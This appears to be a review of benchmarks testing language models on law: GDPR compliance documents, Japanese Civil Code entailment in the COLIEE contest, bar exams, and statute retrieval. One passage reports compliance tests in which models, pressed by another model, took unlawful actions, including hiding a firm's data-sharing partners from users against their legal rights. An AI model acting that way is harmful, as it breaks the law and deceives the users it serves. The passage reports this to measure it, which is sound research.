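*From Regulation to Implementation* (Bücheler, Watson and Richards, 2026) looked at documents that firms have to produce, including the data protection impact assessment under Article 35. In this assessment, a firm has to describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures against those risks. Judging proportionality involves much the same weighing as Article 6(1)(f).

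Five models wrote data protection impact assessments for the same invented scenario, 20 times with each of four prompts. With the least detailed prompt, the model decided which sections the document needed. Another prompt quoted Article 35(7), and a third summarised it in plain language. The most detailed prompt split the four required parts into 21 items, including the legal basis, the storage period and the risk that remains after the safeguards.

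The consistency score measures whether the same fields appeared in each run, and 1.00 means that every field appeared every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.57 when it chose the sections itself, 0.51 with the text of the article and 0.77 with the 21-item checklist. GPT-4o scored 0.43, 0.49 and 0.77 on the same prompts. Quoting the law therefore made little difference, while the checklist made the documents much more consistent. Most scores were 1.00 for a comparison document, a battery's digital record with a fixed official template.

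Models that answer consistently do not always answer well. Qwen2.5 7B was the most consistent model on impact assessments, scoring about 0.9 with every prompt, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral's 8B model included more of the required fields. Across the models, fewer than half of the assessments covered how the firm would ensure compliance, and several models often left out the remaining risk or the storage period.

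Bücheler and colleagues measured completeness against their own template, so an assessment gets credit for a section on risks even if it rates a serious risk as negligible. The most detailed prompt also named many of the things that the template looks for, so some of the improvement shows only that models can follow a checklist. Even with that prompt, the assessment may include different sections from one run to the next, which is a good reason for a firm to write the checklist first.

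### Turning the regulation into a program

*Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to translate every provision of the GDPR into code, with separate parts for when the provision applies, what counts as compliance, and how it affects other provisions, such as by creating an exception. GPT-5 then reviews and corrects the code over up to ten rounds. For each case, the system turns the conditions into questions about who had to do what, when and where. A small model, Qwen2.5 7B, answers them with "true", "false" or "no information", and the code uses the answers to determine which articles the organisation violated.

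The researchers assembled a new collection of 406 decisions, but these come from South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission and apply Korean law. For the GDPR, they reused the cases of Li and colleagues, so they did not test models on new decisions by European authorities.

They made the task harder by scoring the articles that the system identified as violated, instead of a single verdict on the case. Their measure, the F1 score, runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a system misses violations or alleges false ones. On the GDPR, Qwen2.5 7B scored 43.5 when it simply answered a prompt and 61.2 with the code. The same small model had reached 89% when Li and colleagues asked only for a verdict. Detecting a violation is evidently much easier than identifying the rule it breaks, which a firm needs to know to fix the problem.

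Most of the gain came from fewer false accusations. The system found 74.7% of the violated articles with the code and 72.8% without it. Calculated from the published figures, the share of alleged violations that were real rose from about 30% to about 50%, so a compliance officer would still have to discard about half of the warnings.

The code was useful in the Korean cases. In one, an organisation told people about a data breach soon after it received the results of an investigation, and GPT-5 classified this as on time. But the duty to notify people "without delay" had begun four months earlier, when the police reported the breach to the organisation. The questions about time made the system check when the duty had started. The same mistake can happen with Article 33 GDPR, because its 72 hours run from when the controller becomes aware of the breach.

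Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their review rounds check whether the code is well formed, but not whether it preserves the meaning of the law. The GDPR score was 12.7 points lower after 14 rounds than after ten.

Some legal questions also don't fit well into true-or-false conditions. "Did the organisation notify the authority within 72 hours?" suits this method well, but "Do the members' interests override the association's?" does not. A program can pass the second question to the small model, but the model then has to do all the weighing in a single step, and the code around it only makes the answer look more rigorous.

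The gain might also shrink with a stronger model. GPT-5 answering directly scored 90.7% and 78.8% on two tests of American law, against 92.0% and 82.7% for the code with its small model. Kim and colleagues did not report GPT-5's score on the GDPR cases when it answered directly.

### Is an authority's decision a sound reference answer?

A supervisory authority's decision has advantages as a reference answer because officials have investigated the facts, heard the organisation and given reasons, which a researcher could not do for thousands of questions. Few lawyers would dispute the result for clear breaches, such as a clinic emailing its patient list to the wrong person.

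Courts can overturn authorities' decisions on harder questions. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tennis association €525,000 because it considered that a purely commercial interest could not be a legitimate interest. The association challenged the fine, and in October 2024 the Court of Justice held that a commercial interest can be legitimate if it is not contrary to the law. The Court doubted that the association had needed to share the data without asking its members, but left that question to the court in Amsterdam. A test based on the authority's decision would have "prohibited" as the correct answer. That answer may still be correct, but the Court rejected the authority's reason for it, so a model that gave the same reason would get full marks despite misstating the law.

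Anyone who uses a regulator's decision as a reference answer has to check what happened to it afterwards. In 2022 Britain's Information Commissioner fined Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs of faces from the internet, £7.5 million. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because it found that the law did not cover the company's services to foreign police forces. In 2025 a higher tribunal disagreed and sent the case back.

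Some GDPR questions also have different answers in different member states. Article 8 sets 16 as the age from which children can consent to online services on their own, but lets member states lower it to 13. Germany kept 16 and Austria chose 14, so an app that relies on a 15-year-old's consent can be lawful in Austria but unlawful in Germany. Li and colleagues collected cases from across the EU, but their prompt mentions only "GDPR" and has no place to state the country. This makes no difference for many cases, but some cannot be answered without knowing the country.

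Authorities also mostly publish decisions in which they found a violation, so researchers have few official examples of lawful conduct. Li and colleagues used privacy policies instead, but these are a weak substitute. One of their two collections dates from 2016, two years before the GDPR applied. A large company's policy also does not prove that the company complies. In 2019, for example, the French authority fined Google €50 million, partly because its information for users was unclear and hard to find.

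Researchers could reduce these problems by recording the authority, date and any appeal for each case, and leaving out cases still in dispute. For questions of balance, they could accept more than one reading if a good source supports it, as the Luxembourg experts did. The score would then depend on the reasons given, which a lawyer would have to judge, and that costs far more than counting matches.

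### Knowing the law and obeying it

Other tests measure whether a model obeys the law while it works, rather than whether it answers legal questions correctly. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models harmless-looking office tasks that could be done lawfully or unlawfully, in six areas of EU law including data protection. Between 38.1% and 55.3% of the models' actions were lawful, and adding the relevant law to the best model's instructions made little difference. Aithos' *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance* describes LARA, a harsher test from May 2026 on four principles of the GDPR and six provisions of the EU's AI Act. The twelve models complied in between 7% and 54% of runs on average, and Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate. In one scenario, a financial firm had told its assistant never to disclose its data-sharing partnerships,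 although users have a right to know who receives their data. Claude Opus 4.7 questioned the instruction every time but still followed it in 8% of runs. These rates do not predict how often an assistant breaks the law in ordinary use, because Aithos designed every task so that it could be completed only by breaking the law, and had another model press the tested model to do so.

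## Can models tell what follows from a civil code article?

A wrong answer about the GDPR may come from missing an article, misreading one or misjudging a fact, and most of the tests described so far cannot show which. The Competition on Legal Information Extraction and Entailment (COLIEE), a yearly contest on the Japanese Civil Code, tests the reading alone. A system receives a statement and the articles that decide it, and must answer whether the statement follows from them. Researchers call this an entailment question.

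The organisers work at universities and institutes in Japan and Canada and have run the contest since 2014. They take the statements from the multiple-choice part of the Japanese bar exam, which future judges, prosecutors and attorneys must pass. Professional examiners wrote the statements and official answers, whereas a language model wrote the questions in some of the GDPR tests. The answers are also more settled than a data protection authority's decision, which a court may overturn.

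### A minor's bicycle under Article 5

Article 5 of the Japanese Civil Code protects minors, who since 2022 are people under 18. Its first paragraph requires a minor to get consent from a legal representative, usually a parent, for a juridical act. A juridical act is one intended to have legal effects, such as making a contract. A clause beginning "provided, however" exempts acts that only give the minor a right or release the minor from a duty. Under the second paragraph, an act that lacked the necessary consent is valid unless the minor or the representative cancels it.

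The statement "A 16-year-old may accept a bicycle as a gift without her parents' consent" follows from Article 5, so the answer is yes. Japanese law treats a gift as a contract, so accepting one is a juridical act and falls under the general rule requiring consent. But the exception applies here, because she becomes the owner of the bicycle and owes nothing in return.

The statement "A 16-year-old may buy a bicycle without her parents' consent if it costs less than half its value" does not follow, so the answer is no. The deal is good for her and she acquires a right here too, but she has to pay, so she does not *merely* acquire a right. A reader who remembers the exception as "minors may do what benefits them" would answer correctly about the gift but not about the purchase.

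Real exam statements work the same way. One from 2026 concerns a person who looks after someone else's affairs unasked, for example by mending an absent neighbour's roof. According to the statement, a helper who acted against the neighbour's will cannot recover even useful expenses. This is false because Article 702(3) allows the helper to recover them to the extent that the neighbour still benefits.

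### Task 4, Task 3 and the rules on models

In Task 4, the organisers supply the relevant articles. In Task 3, the system must first find them among 725 articles of the Code. Task 3 entrants used to submit only a list of articles, but Satoh's *COLIEE2026 Call for Participation* (2026) also requires a yes/no answer. Because both tasks use the same statements, the organisers released the Task 4 files two days after Task 3 closed, so that entrants couldn't take the relevant articles from them. There were 82 statements in 2026, half of them true, and guessing would get about 41 right.

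Goebel, Kano and colleagues (2026) report in *The COLIEE 2025 Competition on Legal Information Extraction and Entailment* that the organisers have allowed only open models since 2025, so that others can reproduce the results. For 2026, the models also had to date from before 15 July 2025, because newer ones might have been trained on the test questions. The results therefore exclude the leading commercial models and lag behind what the newest models can do.

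### From grammar to language models

In the contest's early years, entrants wrote programs that analysed sentences. One team in EasyChair's *COLIEE 2017* matched the verbs of the statement and the article, along with who did what to whom and under which conditions. The team shared second place in its task.

Language models later became the leading approach. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report in *NOWJ@COLIEE 2025* that the 2024 winner of Task 4 fine-tuned a model, that is, trained an existing model further on solved examples of the task. Nguyen and colleagues also tested three open models, which got 72% to 82% of the 2023 statements right and 73% to 86% of the 2024 ones, depending on the model and the prompt. In 2025 the best entry reached 90.4% and the runner-up 82.2%. In 2026 eight teams scored above 87%.

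Scores from different years are only roughly comparable, because some exams are harder than others. The system that won in 2026 got 88.2% of the statements right on the 2019 exam and 98.8% on the 2020 exam. Still, easier questions alone can't explain the rise since 2025, because scores rose across the whole upper half of the field.

### 79 out of 82

A team from Durham University won Task 4 in 2026, ahead of ten other teams. Its system, described in *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles* (Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2026), answered 79 of the 82 statements correctly (96.3%).

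Three errors give only a rough estimate of the error rate. If the 82 statements are like a random sample of those the examiners might set, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) puts the system's long-run accuracy between about 90% and 99%. A system that is right 90% of the time would score 79 or more by luck about three times in 100. The runner-up got 78 right, which gives a range of roughly 88% to 98%. Only one statement separates the top two teams, so the contest does not show which system is more accurate on the Code.

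### Why a vote beats a single model

Alshehri and colleagues put each statement to several existing models and counted the answers as votes. The basic version has nine voters, built from six models in three families: DeepSeek, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Some models vote more than once, with a different prompt each time. With one prompt, the model gives only a verdict. With another, it lists the article's requirements and the statement's claims, compares them and checks the exceptions. With a third, it follows a scheme that law students learn: issue, rule, application, conclusion.

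The winning entry took the majority answer of three groups of voters, rather than a plain vote of nine. In one group, three models reassessed the statement when the vote was close. The table compares the versions on 258 statements from the 2018 to 2020 exams, which the team used for development, and on the contest's 82 statements.

| Set-up | Development statements | Contest statements |
|---|---|---|
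| Best fine-tuned model | 77.3% | not entered |
| Best single set-up (Qwen3-235B, majority of three tries) | 84.9% | not entered |
| One model with three prompts (Llama 3.3 70B) | 87.2% | not entered |
| Plain vote of nine set-ups | 91.9% | 77 of 82 |
| Nine votes, two of them from a second look | 92.6% | 79 of 82 |
| Majority of three groups (the winner) | 93.0% | 79 of 82 |

A majority vote corrects one set-up's error only if most of the set-ups are right. The nine set-ups averaged about 83% accuracy on the development statements. If their errors were independent, a majority of nine would be wrong on only about one statement in 100. The plain vote was wrong on about eight in 100, so several set-ups often got the same statements wrong.

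Mixing model families reduces this overlap. Two set-ups from different families disagreed on 17.5% of the statements, and two from the same family on 11.4%. This is probably why a middling model can be worth including. Qwen2.5 72B scored 82.9% on its own, but the winning system scored 3.5 points lower without it.

The gap between 93.0% and 84.9% somewhat overstates the benefit of voting. The researchers picked the nine voters by trying out combinations on the same 258 statements, which favours combinations that happened to be lucky on them. But the plain vote did no worse on the new contest statements. The team did not enter its best single set-up in the contest, so the results do not show how much better the vote was than that set-up.

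Disagreement may also be a useful warning sign. For 81% of the statements that the vote still got wrong, answers had differed across both model families and prompts. A firm could put a question to several models and send split votes to a lawyer. That looks more promising than relying on a model's stated confidence, which was a poor guide in Alrajeh's test. But Alshehri and colleagues do not report how often votes split on statements that the vote got right, so the lawyer's workload is unknown. The vote was also unanimous on one of the three contest errors.

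### Fine-tuning did worse

A fine-tuned system won the contest in 2024, so the Durham team tried fine-tuning too. They trained models in five configurations on up to 10,525 solved examples, but none matched the 84.9% scored by the best set-up without fine-tuning. The best fine-tuned model, a Japanese model with 8 billion parameters, scored 77.3%. The worst, Qwen2.5 32B, scored 52.8%, little better than chance. Alshehri and colleagues conclude that with so few examples, a model's original training matters more than fine-tuning.

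That reading is sensible for someone choosing between the two methods. The comparison is weaker evidence about fine-tuning itself, because the two tuned models they name are far smaller than Qwen3-235B. A fair test would compare each model before and after fine-tuning.

Shin (2026), in *XLaw-JP-27B*, made that comparison on the whole multiple-choice part of the bar exam, which is worth 175 points. Shin first fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on 15,000 artificial legal examples with short answers. Its score fell from 105 to 70 because it had learned to answer briefly and stopped working through the statements. Shin then used 150 of the model's own correct answers to older exams, with their long reasoning, and some contract reviews. This raised the average score by about 3 points on the 2024 exam and 7 or 8 on the 2026 exam. These gains are smaller than the 10 to 16 points by which single runs of the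 same system can differ. The 35-point drop is much larger, which suggests that badly chosen examples can lower a score more than well-chosen ones can raise it.

### When the system has to find the articles first

A team from Hanoi won Task 3 of COLIEE 2026 with 78 of 82 correct answers. Their system, described in *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (Ngo, Le and colleagues, 2026), fetched the 20 articles closest in meaning to the statement and reordered them by relevance. Qwen3-235B then answered with the help of similar solved questions. The system found every relevant article (100% recall).

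But the winning system hardly narrowed down the relevant articles. The contest also scores the articles a system submits to support its answer, on a scale from 0 to 1 that favours recall. The winner's 0.22 corresponds to roughly one relevant article in every 20 submitted. The runner-up answered 74 statements correctly and scored 0.78 for its articles. A client who wanted to check an answer would be better off with the runner-up's system, because a verdict backed by 20 articles leaves the reader to do most of the checking.

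Ngo and colleagues attribute the gain to the reordering step, because two other entries without it got 73 right. Those entries also used a different model, DeepSeek-R1, so either difference could explain the gain.

The Durham team's results suggest that the model mattered. Its entry used Qwen2.5 72B and placed 14th of 22 in Task 3, with 65 correct answers (79.3%). After the contest, the team kept the same retrieved articles but switched to Qwen3-235B and the prompt with the law student's scheme, and the score rose to 75 (91.5%). At one point the team attributes the rise to the model alone, although the prompt changed too. The team also knew the official answers by then, so the new score is not a blind result like the winner's.

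The voting system did worse here than the single strong model. The plain vote of nine got 77 statements right with the articles supplied, but 71 with the articles the program found. The search missed a relevant article for only four statements, so the weaker voters were confused mostly by the irrelevant articles, and their votes counted as much as those of the stronger voters. Voting across model families helps when all the voters can handle the material.

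### The same model with another prompt

In Task 4, the Hanoi team entered DeepSeek-V3 with two prompts. The first included 12 similar solved questions, six answered yes and six answered no, and the model got 72 of 82 right. The second had no examples and told the model to break down the rule, identify the facts, check whether they fall under the rule, and reject the statement at any mismatch or logical gap. With this prompt, the model got 41 right.

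A program that always answered "no" would also have scored 50%, because 41 of the 82 statements were false. Ngo and colleagues suspect that the strict instructions pushed the model towards rejecting everything. A fault in the software that read the answers could have had the same effect. The team had no warning, because the same prompt had scored between 78% and 90% on the 2018 to 2020 exams. A firm that writes its own prompt for legal questions should therefore keep testing it on new questions.

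### How models misread an article

In two of the winner's three errors, most voters mistook an exception clause beginning with *tadashi* ("provided that") for a denial of the main rule. Article 5, for example, requires a minor to have her parents' consent, except for gifts and the like. Given the statement "A 16-year-old needs her parents' consent to buy a bicycle", a model making this mistake would answer "no", although buying a bicycle falls outside the exception.

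The third error involved the difference between *subete no* ("all") and *izureka no* ("any"). All nine voters wrongly answered "yes", so a user would have had no hint from the vote that there was a problem. Suppose a rule lets co-owners rebuild a shared house if all of them agree. The statement "They may rebuild it if any of them agrees" has nearly the same wording but would let them rebuild even if one co-owner objected.

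To study more errors, Alshehri and colleagues collected the written reasoning of five models on 965 older statements. Of the 4,825 answers, 813 were wrong. Negation was a frequent problem. Qwen3-235B did not mention a negation that appeared in the article in 56.1% of its wrong answers, compared with 25.5% for DeepSeek-R1. A model that overlooks the "not" in Article 5's exception clause would conclude that gifts need consent too.

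A model can also notice a negation and apply it to the wrong thing. Under Article 5, a minor does not need consent to accept a gift. A model that applied the "not" to accepting the gift would conclude that the minor cannot accept it. Alshehri and colleagues classed 71.1% of Qwen2.5 72B's wrong answers as this kind of error. Japanese statutes add difficulty by using double negatives, such as a rule that a person "cannot" do something "unless" a condition holds.

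DeepSeek-R1 had a different weakness. In 19.3% of its wrong answers, it relied on articles of the Code that it had not been given. This breaks the rules of Task 4, where the answer must follow from the given text, but it is sometimes necessary in legal practice. For example, under Article 6, a minor whose parents allow her to run a shop can act as an adult in matters of that business, so she may order stock without asking them. A reader with only Article 5 would wrongly conclude that she needs their consent. However, a model that draws on other articles may recall them inaccurately or use ones that do not apply.

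Some systems also lean towards "yes". Llama 3.3 70B was the only one of the five models whose errors were mostly wrong "yes" answers (54.2%). The Durham team's best official entry in Task 3 leaned much further, answering "yes" to 51 of the 82 statements, though only 41 were true. One likely reason is that examiners often write a false statement by copying an article and changing one detail, so most of its wording matches the law. For someone who asks "may I do this?", a wrong "yes" is usually the more harmful mistake.

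In its prompts for Task 4, the team tried to correct the models' lean toward one answer by telling them that about half of the statements were true. This works in an exam where that share is known, but nobody knows what share of clients' questions should be answered yes.

### How far to trust the error counts

The percentages for negation come from a program that checked whether the article contained certain expressions and whether the model's reasoning also used them. This keyword matching can show that a model mentioned a negation and still answered wrongly, but not that the negation caused the error. It can also miss cases where a model takes account of an exception without using any of the listed words.

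The published rates also cover only wrong answers. If Qwen3-235B fails to mention negations just as often when it answers correctly, the 56.1% does not explain its errors. The three contest errors are better evidence because the researchers describe what went wrong in each, but three cases are too few to tell how common a type of error is.

For the Task 3 entry that leaned towards "yes", Alshehri and colleagues report 14 errors, 12 of them wrong yeses and two wrong noes, but its score of 65 out of 82 means 17 errors. The reported count of 51 yeses doesn't fit 17 errors either. Only 41 statements were true, so wrong yeses must outnumber wrong noes by ten, which makes the total number of errors even. At least one of the published figures must be wrong. The entry probably did lean towards "yes", because 51 yeses against 41 true statements is a wide gap.

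### The rest of the bar exam

COLIEE's statute tasks cover only the Civil Code. Cao, Nishino and colleagues (2025) built *JBE-QA* from all three subjects in the multiple-choice part of the Japanese bar exam, using questions from 2015 to 2024. They split the questions into 3,464 single statements, with 1,998 on the Civil Code, 811 on the Penal Code and 655 on the Constitution. They asked 26 models whether each statement was true, without giving them any reference material.

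Scores run from 0 to 1, and random guessing scores about 0.49. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 0.861, when it reasoned before answering and was given four solved examples. The best open-weight model, a version of Llama 3.3 with further training on Japanese text, reached 0.731. Newer models have replaced most of the 26 models.

Some low scores came from answer format rather than legal errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.055 because it added an explanation after its verdict, and the scoring program counted any answer other than a bare 1 or 0 as "false". When given four examples of the expected format, the same model scored 0.751.

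Questions on the Constitution were generally easier than those on the two codes. Opus 4.1 scored 0.918 on the Constitution and 0.853 on the Civil Code in its best set-up. The models probably saw the Constitution's rules more often in training, because it has only 103 articles and people write about it far more than about details such as mortgage rules.

Shin found the reverse. On whole exam questions, with provisions and case summaries in its prompt, XLaw-JP-27B earned 87% of the points in civil law but only 49% in constitutional law. Shin attributes this to the constitutional questions depending on how courts have reasoned about rights, while the searched material is mostly statutes. The two findings are compatible, because supplying articles helps a great deal with a detailed code and much less when the answer depends on court judgments.

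All 26 models failed a question about arson. A man who lives alone burns down his own insured house to collect the insurance money and endangers the public. The statement to judge is that he commits arson of an uninhabited building belonging to another person. The statement is true even though he lived in the house and owned it, because the courts call a building uninhabited if nobody except the offender lives in it, and the Penal Code treats an insured building as if it belonged to someone else. A correct answer depends on these special meanings of "uninhabited" and "belonging to another person."

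A closed-book test cannot distinguish forgetting a rule from misreading it. Shin's results on 511 older COLIEE statements come closer to doing so. The fine-tuned model's accuracy was 64.8% without any legal text and 80.6% with the right articles in the prompt. Supplying the articles removed less than half of the errors, and the model still misjudged about one statement in five.

Much larger models score close to full marks on this part of the exam. In Shin's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 173 of 175 points on the 2024 questions and 171 on the 2026 questions. People who passed in 2026 averaged 126.2. Both sets of questions were public before the model's release, so it may have seen some of the answers, but memorization alone is unlikely to explain scores so far above that average.

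### What yes/no statements leave out

Each statement tests one reading step, while a client's problem usually takes several. A system that judges 96.3% of statements correctly would get five out of five right 83% of the time, if its errors are independent. At 80.6%, it would do so about a third of the time. Some exam questions require correct verdicts on four or five statements at once, and Shin's system earned only 33% of the points on those.

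The exam statements supply many of the facts a model needs. A statement about Article 5, for example, specifies that the buyer is a minor and that her parents did not consent. A shop that wants to know whether a sale will stand may not know the buyer's age, or whether a parent's shrug at the till counts as consent. A good adviser would ask, but models in the contest can only answer yes or no.

Every statement also has an official answer, so examiners have to avoid points on which lawyers reasonably differ. This limits how well the contest can test open terms. For example, Article 5 lets a minor spend money from a parent for the purpose the parent specified. If that purpose is "school supplies", a shop might well have to decide whether a tablet counts, but an examiner would do better to leave that question out.

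A model can also reach a correct verdict but cite a doubtful source. In one of Shin's examples, the model correctly judged a statement about helping someone without being asked, and cited a Supreme Court judgment in support. The judgment's docket number was not in the supplied material, and Shin could not verify it. Cao and colleagues chose the multiple-choice part of the bar exam because it tests legal knowledge more than the ability to apply it. The essay part tests legal analysis and argument.

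## Does giving a model the text of the law improve its answers?

In Shin's test on the Japanese Civil Code, someone picked out the right articles in advance, and putting them in the prompt removed less than half of the model's errors. When a tenant asks a chatbot about her deposit, a program has to search the code for the relevant articles, so the answer depends on both what the search returns and how the model interprets it.

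### From a tenant's story to two sections of the BGB

In the example from Prior and colleagues, a tenant ended her lease on 31 December 2003 and could not get her deposit back after the landlord changed. An acquaintance asks what deadline she has for demanding the money and, if necessary, suing for it. A program called an embedding model converts the question and the sections of the law into lists of numbers, and the sections closest to the question go into the language model's prompt.

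One of the two sections on the reference list, § 566a ("Rent security deposit"), makes a new landlord responsible for returning the deposit. It calls the deposit a *Mietsicherheit* instead of a *Kaution*, the word German tenants usually use, but an embedding model can often match synonyms.

§ 548 is much harder to find. Its heading is "Limitation of compensation claims and of the right of removal", and it gives the landlord six months after getting the flat back to claim compensation for damage. The question doesn't mention damage. A lawyer thinks of § 548 because landlords who keep a deposit usually do so to pay for repairs, but that link isn't in the question or the section.

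The list is open to argument. It omits § 195, which sets the general three-year limit for the tenant's own claim, so a search would get no credit for finding it. The questions come from GerLayQA, which *STARD* (2024), a Chinese study of searches by non-lawyers, describes as 21,000 lay questions with lawyers' answers, tied to provisions. The provisions one lawyer chose to cite are a reasonable but incomplete reference.

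### Where to cut the code

Prior and colleagues compared 21 ways of splitting and indexing the 2,455 sections of the BGB on 525 such questions. For each question, the program returned ten sections. They did not test the answers a model would write.

In § 535, on leases, for example, the first subsection lists the landlord's duties and the second obliges the tenant to pay rent. Splitting by subsection keeps these apart, but splitting into windows of equal length can produce a unit that starts halfway through the landlord's duty to maintain the flat and runs on into the tenant's duty to pay rent.

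The best methods split the law along the legislator's divisions. Subsections reached a recall of 0.47, whole sections 0.46, and single sentences slightly less, but these differences were too small to be reliable. Fixed windows did worst, along with a method in which a language model decides where each unit ends. That method also took 9 to 12 hours to build its index, compared with 51 seconds for whole sections.

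The researchers explain that when a unit combines sentences from different sections, its list of numbers averages them all. One method grouped sentences from §§ 107, 108 and 111, which all deal with minors who act without a parent's consent. The group's list of numbers represents that general topic, so it is further from a question that only § 111 answers than § 111's own list would be. The scoring may also have slightly favoured the simple methods, because the reference lists name whole sections.

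With a recall of 0.47, the best search still missed, on average, more than half of the relevant sections, although questions had only 1.7 of them on average and the program could return ten.

The GDPR is easier to search than the BGB. *StrucChunk* (2026) put each unit's place in the law, such as its chapter and article number, in front of its text. On 501 questions about the regulation, the first five results then had a recall of 0.908, against 0.798 for a plainer way of splitting the text. *StrucChunk* attributes this result to the GDPR's short, distinctive titles, such as "Right to erasure". The two studies used different questions, so the gap between 0.47 for the BGB and 0.908 for the GDPR does not show how much harder the BGB is to search.

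Searching larger collections of law is harder. Researchers working on Belgian law built early test collections for this kind of search. The first, from 2022, has more than 1,100 questions in French and, according to *Finding the Law* (2023), over 22,600 articles from 32 codes. *Interpretable Long-Form Legal Question Answering with Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2023) added a collection of 1,868 questions with long answers by legal experts. Only 10.4% of its questions point to a particular paragraph of an article, so a search can score well by finding the right article and still leave the reader to find the right sentence. *GreekBarRetrieval* (2026) uses 283 bar exam cases and 6,308 articles. Of these cases, 56.9% need more than one article, and 21.2% need articles from more than one law.

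### Articles that depend on other articles

Searching for legal texts by meaning works particularly poorly when one article applies rules from others, a technique Japanese lawyers call *junyo*. For example, Article 701 of the Japanese Civil Code covers people who help someone unasked, such as a neighbour who mends an absent owner's roof. It does not list their duties in full, but applies several articles on agents who act under a mandate. If the neighbour also collects rent from the owner's tenant, a model needs both Article 646, which requires agents under a mandate to hand over money they receive, and Article 701, which extends that duty to unasked helpers without mentioning money.

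*大規模言語モデルを用いた End-to-Endの法令あてはめとその出力を利用した検索拡張手法の検証* (榊原, 李 and 吉岡, 2026), a Hokkaido University study, tried to fetch both texts. The researchers tested two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4, on 182 bar exam statements from 2023 and 2024. Each model first judged the statements from memory and quoted the article it relied on. Many quotations were wrong, but they often shared words with the real article, so the researchers used them as extra search queries. For each article found, the program then added any article linked to it by *junyo*.

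An ordinary word search for five articles found about 70% of the articles needed. The models' own quotations added between 0.3% and 4.4%, and the *junyo* links, which lead from an article to the rules it borrows, added at most 1.4%. Accuracy rose in some set-ups and fell in others. Probably few of these statements depend on a borrowed rule. If so, the test cannot show whether following the links would help with questions that do.

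Alshehri and colleagues used a simpler method in their entry for the COLIEE contest. Their program looked for article numbers in the ten articles its search returned and added the articles cited, which usually brought the total to between 11 and 17. It did not add articles that cite the ones it found, so finding Article 701 led it to Article 646, but not the reverse.

Better evidence for following references comes from South Korean fire-safety law. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) collected 876 questions that people had sent to the National Fire Agency, with the officials' answers, in *Beyond Case Law*. One person asked how to measure the floor area of a storey with an open corridor. The area matters because a storey with too few openings for its area counts as "windowless" and needs extra equipment. The fire-safety decree defines a windowless storey but refers to a building decree for how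 to measure the area. The question resembles the fire-safety decree much more than the building decree, which has the answer.

The program gave extra weight to provisions cited by those the search had ranked highly. This raised recall in the first ten results from 48.7% to 53.3% with the weaker of two embedding models, and from 53.8% to 54.7% with the stronger one. Using references therefore helped, but recall stayed below 55% with both models.

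### Better answers or better citations?

In *GAIus*, Matak and Chudziak (2025) tested whether better search improves answers about the Polish Civil Code. They used 146 questions from the entrance exams for legal apprenticeships. Each question has three options, and a system had to choose one and cite the article that supports it.

The gAIus system first has the model turn the question into a general search term, so "Who can be incapacitated?" becomes "Incapacitation". The program then slides the term along the text of each article, counts how many letters match at each position, and uses the highest count as the article's score. The method imitates how a law student skims the code for a familiar word. The model receives the 50 highest-scoring articles and can search again if they don't help.

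| System | Right answer | Right article | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no search | 101 | 58 | 46 |
| GPT-4o-mini, search by embeddings | 130 | 128 | 117 |
| GPT-4o-mini, gAIus | 128 | 139 | 126 |
| GPT-4o, no search | 127 | 106 | 98 |

Matak and Chudziak report that with gAIus's search, GPT-4o-mini gave the right answer and cited the right article on 86% of questions, up from 31%. Counting answers alone, its score rose from 69% to 88%, about the level that the larger GPT-4o reached without the search. The search therefore improved the citations much more than the answers.

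One question was whether a firm can limit a *prokura*, a broad commercial power of attorney, with effect against outsiders. The correct answer is that it cannot, unless a specific provision allows it. GPT-4o chose "never" and quoted a nonexistent provision, Article 109³ § 2, without the exception. With gAIus, the older GPT-3.5 found the real provision, Article 109¹ § 2, and answered correctly, but cited it as "Article 1091" because the software had lost the superscript when converting the code to plain text. A reader looking up that number would search near the end of the code instead of near the beginning.

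The models are old, and the exam questions are easy for anyone who has the right article. Newer models can do so well on such exams that their answers can no longer be used to judge whether a search is good. *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026) reports this problem with its model.

The articles may also fail to help because the model misreads them. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) tested models that are now old on yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the American states, using tables that government lawyers had compiled. Retrieval raised average accuracy from 54% to 66%. In 30 answers checked by hand, the search had returned the right provision 93% of the time, but the model cited it only 73% of the time, and when it did, it still answered wrongly about one time in five. For example, Gemini reported that Colorado's definition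 of an employer uses a threshold of 20 days and the federal definition 20 weeks, but both require employment on 20 days that fall in different weeks.

Some automatic scores understate the benefit of retrieval. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested the model Qwen2.5 on a financial rulebook. On a measure that compares answers with the relevant passages, it scored 0.668 with retrieval and 0.657 without. The answers without retrieval were vague, so they contradicted the passages less often and lost few points. According to the paper, the main benefit of retrieval is that a lawyer can trace an answer to a specific provision and check it.

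### Public-law exams with the ideal statutes

Giving a model the text of the law helps less on longer tasks. In GPBam, Zubaer and colleagues gave seven models 81 German public-law exam cases, with no statutes, with retrieved statutes, and with the statutes that the reference solution cites. The cases mostly concern the relationship between citizens and the state, not the civil code, and 39% of the provisions in the solutions come from state law, mainly Bavarian. GPBam is still the most direct test of how much the text of the law adds to a full legal opinion. Three of the seven models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6 35B and GPT-OSS-120B) also graded the opinions from 0 to 100, and no human graded them. The researchers estimate that the graders' bias toward their own work raised these three models' scores without statutes by 1.6 to 2.7 points.

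| Model | No statutes | Ten passages from a standard search | Ideal statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.8 | 45.1 | 47.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.9 | 34.0 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 30.6 | 31.5 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 30.6 | 28.5 | 32.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29.8 | 29.3 | 35.6 |
| Magistral Small | 23.3 | 21.5 | 25.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 22.0 | 19.5 | 25.2 |

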